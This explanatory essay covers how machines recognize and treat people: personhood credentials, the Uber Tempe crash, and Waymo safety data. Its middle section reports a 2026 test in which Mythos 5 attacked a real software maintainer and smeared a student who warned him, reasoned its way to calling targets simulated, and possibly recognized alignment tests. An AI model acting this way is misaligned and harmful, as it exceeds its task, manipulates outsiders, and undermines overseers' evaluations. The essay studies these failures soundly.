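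To get a credential, Ms. A could go to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a person and that it hasn't already given her one. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When a website later requires proof, the phone uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a number the issuer signed, without revealing anything else.

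The phone also combines the secret number with the website's name to produce a code. The same website always gets the same code, so she can't open a thousand accounts there or return under a new name after a ban. Another website gets a different code, so the two can't tell they have the same visitor.

The scheme could exclude people who have no identity papers, no phone or no way to reach an office. Today they are only unverified, but if most services required the credential, those services would treat them as machines. Ms. A would have the most trouble renewing hers after a stroke, when she would most need her doctor's website. Adler and colleagues recognize unequal access as a problem. Several issuers with different requirements would help, but each additional issuer gives a dishonest person another chance to get an extra credential.

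A stolen credential is harder to detect than a stolen ordinary account, because the privacy that protects Ms. A also protects a thief who has her phone. The issuer could make credentials expire and require people to renew them in person. It could also tie each one to a fingerprint or a face, but that would bring back the weaknesses of cameras and sensors.

Renting is worse because the owner cooperates. Someone who needs money can let a stranger use their credential, and no cryptographic check will reveal it. Limiting each person to one credential does make renting expensive on a large scale. If a month's rent were $20, someone who wanted 10,000 false accounts on a website would have to find 10,000 willing people and pay $200,000 a month. So credentials are fairly good evidence that many accounts belong to many different people, but weaker evidence that a person is typing in any one of them.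 Some owners will also lend their credentials to their own AI agents for good reasons.

Even a flawless credential of this kind wouldn't establish whom Ms. A's robot should obey, because her nephew is a person too. The robot needs a credential tied to a particular principal, which digital signatures already provide well. Her phone could sign each instruction with a key that only it holds, and the robot could keep a list of what each key is allowed to change. Her daughter's key, for example, could change the medication but not the television. An injected sentence would have no signature and so no authority, however convincing it was. Someone still has to decide who goes on the list, and Kosoy's mathematical definition of the user, which was meant to avoid that step, has not been built. The main failure would be a lost phone, which Ms. A would notice within the hour.

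### Recognizing a person and acting on it

All of these methods assume that a system that knows it is dealing with a person will treat them accordingly. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on this. AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had left the internet connection on and switched off the model's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations.

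In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. A student warned the maintainer about the code, and the model tried to discredit the student from a separate account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI found that no harm resulted. During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise.

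That sounds like a plain failure of recognition. If so, telling the model that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the summary the model had been working from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the model was on the real internet. With each edited summary, they let the model continue its task, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

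The added information changed the model's answers but not its behavior. After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the researchers compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends partly on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

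The models could often identify a person correctly when asked, but their answers had little influence on what they did. One possible reason is that their training carried over well to answering questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, its reasoning tended to favor conclusions that let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the most likely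 motive is finishing the task.

This is the danger of putting a recognizer inside a goal, and it arose without an outside attacker. Mythos 5 could complete its task in this way only if the maintainer didn't count as a person, and its judgment shifted toward that conclusion. A robot rewarded for finishing the vacuuming might similarly become too willing to conclude that the shape on the carpet is a coat rather than a person.

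The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a permitted target and could try to reach it by attacking an outsider. The models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in this share of runs:

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
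| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a claim that its tool results were fabricated. By that reasoning, there may have been no real person to recognize. The attack was still outside its assigned task.

A low rate can also have causes other than concern for the outsider. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, as it was for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The other models' reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but their reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much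 of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from the newer models recognizing the test.

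## The 2018 Uber crash, where recognition and prediction failed together

With enough evidence, Mythos 5 would describe its target as a real person, but it attacked anyway. A self-driving car can fail earlier, by not recognizing a person or by misjudging where the person will go. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, made both errors and hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

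The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software had logged how it labeled the woman and the path it predicted for her, so investigators could follow both recognition and prediction almost second by second.

### Labels first, then paths

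Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light. The software first labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that label. A goal was only a direction of travel. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to follow the lane.

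The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other." It treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and had to work out its movement again.

In its fuller description of the design, the NTSB writes that the software could label someone a pedestrian anywhere, but away from a crosswalk it didn't give that person the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction, as long as the "pedestrian" label stayed the same. In another passage, the NTSB gives a slightly different account, writing that the software never labeled the woman a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk.

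The designers had left a common behavior, crossing between intersections, out of the software's list of goals. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators often met people crossing this way, and Uber even trained operators to handle them, so this was not a case of distribution shift.

### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking toward that lane from the car's left. The log shows these labels and predictions:

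| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
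| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it assumed she was standing still and planned to steer around her to the right, which was the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan would no longer work, and the software registered an emergency.

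Even then the software didn't brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, the software waited one second while it rechecked the hazard, without alerting the operator. Uber had designed it to brake hard after that second only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to make the crash less severe. Braking within the software's limits could not prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

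Besides the delay, Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 meters per second squared each second. At that rate, reaching the maximum braking of 7 meters per second squared takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds left. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which cuts the time to 0.35 seconds.

### The person who was supposed to intervene

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. A television show was streaming on her phone during the whole trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

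The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras facing the operators.

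The investigators cite research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Likewise, Ms. A's daughter would probably check less carefully after the robot had handed out every pill correctly for a year than she did in the first week.

### Better recognition or better prediction

A steady and correct label would probably have helped, because the software could then have used the woman's movement to predict that she would cross. But a reasonable label was not always enough. When the software labeled her a bicycle, which is a fair description of someone pushing one, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic.

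Better prediction could have made up for poor recognition. If the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it relabeled her, they would have shown something moving across the road toward the car's lane, even if the software couldn't tell what it was. Instead, after each change it assumed she would move like a typical vehicle or bicycle, much as a digital twin with little information about a person predicts what the average person would do.

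Uber later fixed both problems. Its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point along the road. Uber also removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It labeled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew about. It also tested all the changes together, so the result doesn't show whether recognition or prediction mattered more.

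A much simpler system might have been enough. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although it began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

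### Slowing down for anything unidentified

Another option is a rule that the car must slow down for any object in the road that it can't identify. When the lidar data first led to the label "other", 5.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 100 meters from the point of impact and moving at about 20 meters per second. Stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of

20² ÷ (2 × 100) = 2 meters per second squared,

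which is less than a third of the maximum that the software allowed itself. This ignores the moment the brakes take to respond, but it leaves a wide margin.

To follow the rule, the car only has to detect that something solid is there and know where the road is. It doesn't need to recognize the object, because it responds in the same way to a woman, a bicycle or a mattress. It doesn't need to predict the object's path either, because a car that is already slowing has time to stop wherever the object goes. The rule is also harder to defeat with a disguise, because a printed pattern that hides someone from a camera's person detector doesn't stop laser light from bouncing off them.

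Uber's design did the opposite and treated an unknown object outside the car's path as harmless. This had some justification, because roads are full of things that software can't identify, such as plastic bags and clouds of steam. A car that kept braking for them would be unpleasant to ride in and could cause crashes behind it. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. Slowing down early and gently is less risky than braking hard at the last moment, but it still makes trips longer and lets anyone stop the car by putting a cardboard box in the road.

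The rule's wording also matters. The woman was in the left-turn lanes when the sensors first detected her, so a rule that covered only the car's own lane would not have applied until 1.5 seconds before impact. The software also labeled her a vehicle part of the time, and a rule for unidentified objects does not apply when the software is confident in a wrong label. Designers could handle some of these cases by treating any object whose label keeps changing as unidentified.

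A similar rule would suit Ms. A's robot when it carries a tray down the hall. If it can't tell whether a shape on the floor is a coat or a person, it can stop. But the rule works only where stopping is safe. If the robot can't tell whether the woman asking for heart pills is Ms. A, withholding the pills could also do harm.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Driverless taxis now provide far more evidence about how well machines avoid people. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 87 fewer crashes, which implies about 7 occurred instead of an expected 94. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) puts the distance at 271 million miles. Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles found a 92% reduction, so the result has held up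 as the service has grown.

Waymo compares its injury crashes per million miles with a benchmark rate for human drivers, and counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault. The size of its advantage depends on what counts as a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police.

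These are mostly the company's own figures, but outside researchers have also found a large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The figure covers all kinds of crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and the researchers had to estimate which of Waymo's crashes met that standard (Carrier Management, 2026). They compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years.

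This is strong evidence that a machine can drive among people without hitting them. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from recognizing people and how much from predicting their movements. Some of it must come from replacing drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone.

A current investigation involves a rule much like the one for unidentified objects. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, whether or not they see a child or expect one to run out. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025.

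Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator began examining whether the fix had worked in November 2026, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. A cautious rule can remove a car's need to recognize a child, but the car still has to recognize the signal that triggers the rule and then obey it.

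### Both tasks in one network

Uber's software reduced each object to a single label before predicting its path, so an uncertain guess became a firm assumption. Many newer driving systems instead use one neural network trained to detect objects and forecast their movement together. The forecasting part receives the network's detailed internal description of each object, including how it has moved, and doesn't need a label first.

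An example with made-up numbers shows why this helps. Suppose an object has a 50% chance of being a vehicle, a 30% chance of being a bicycle and a 20% chance of being a pedestrian. Suppose also that a vehicle would have a 2% chance of entering the car's lane, a bicycle 10% and a pedestrian 90%. A system that uses only the most likely label would estimate the risk at 2%. If it used all three possibilities, it would estimate 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, or 22%, which is a good reason to slow down. A combined network doesn't necessarily do this sum explicitly, but it can learn to behave as if it did. When a forecast is wrong, training can also adjust the part of the network that recognizes objects.

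A network that goes straight from sensor data to steering can be harder to investigate after a crash. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. A direct network may leave no such record, which is why many designers make theirs output labels and paths as well.

### Predicting a path and predicting a wish

Predictions of movement are unusually easy to check. Uber's software predicted 2.5 seconds before impact that the woman would travel along the lane to the car's left, but 1.3 seconds later she was in the car's own lane. Every ordinary drive provides many such checks, and engineers can train the software on all of them without asking anyone a question. If Ms. A's robot predicts that she would be happier in a care home, checking the prediction may take years, and it may never be possible if she doesn't move there.

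The car also doesn't need to learn what pedestrians value, because its designers can safely assume that nobody wants to be hit, whether a stranger or Ms. A. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that machines can recognize people and predict where they will walk, but it is very little evidence about whether a machine could work out why the woman in Tempe was crossing the road.
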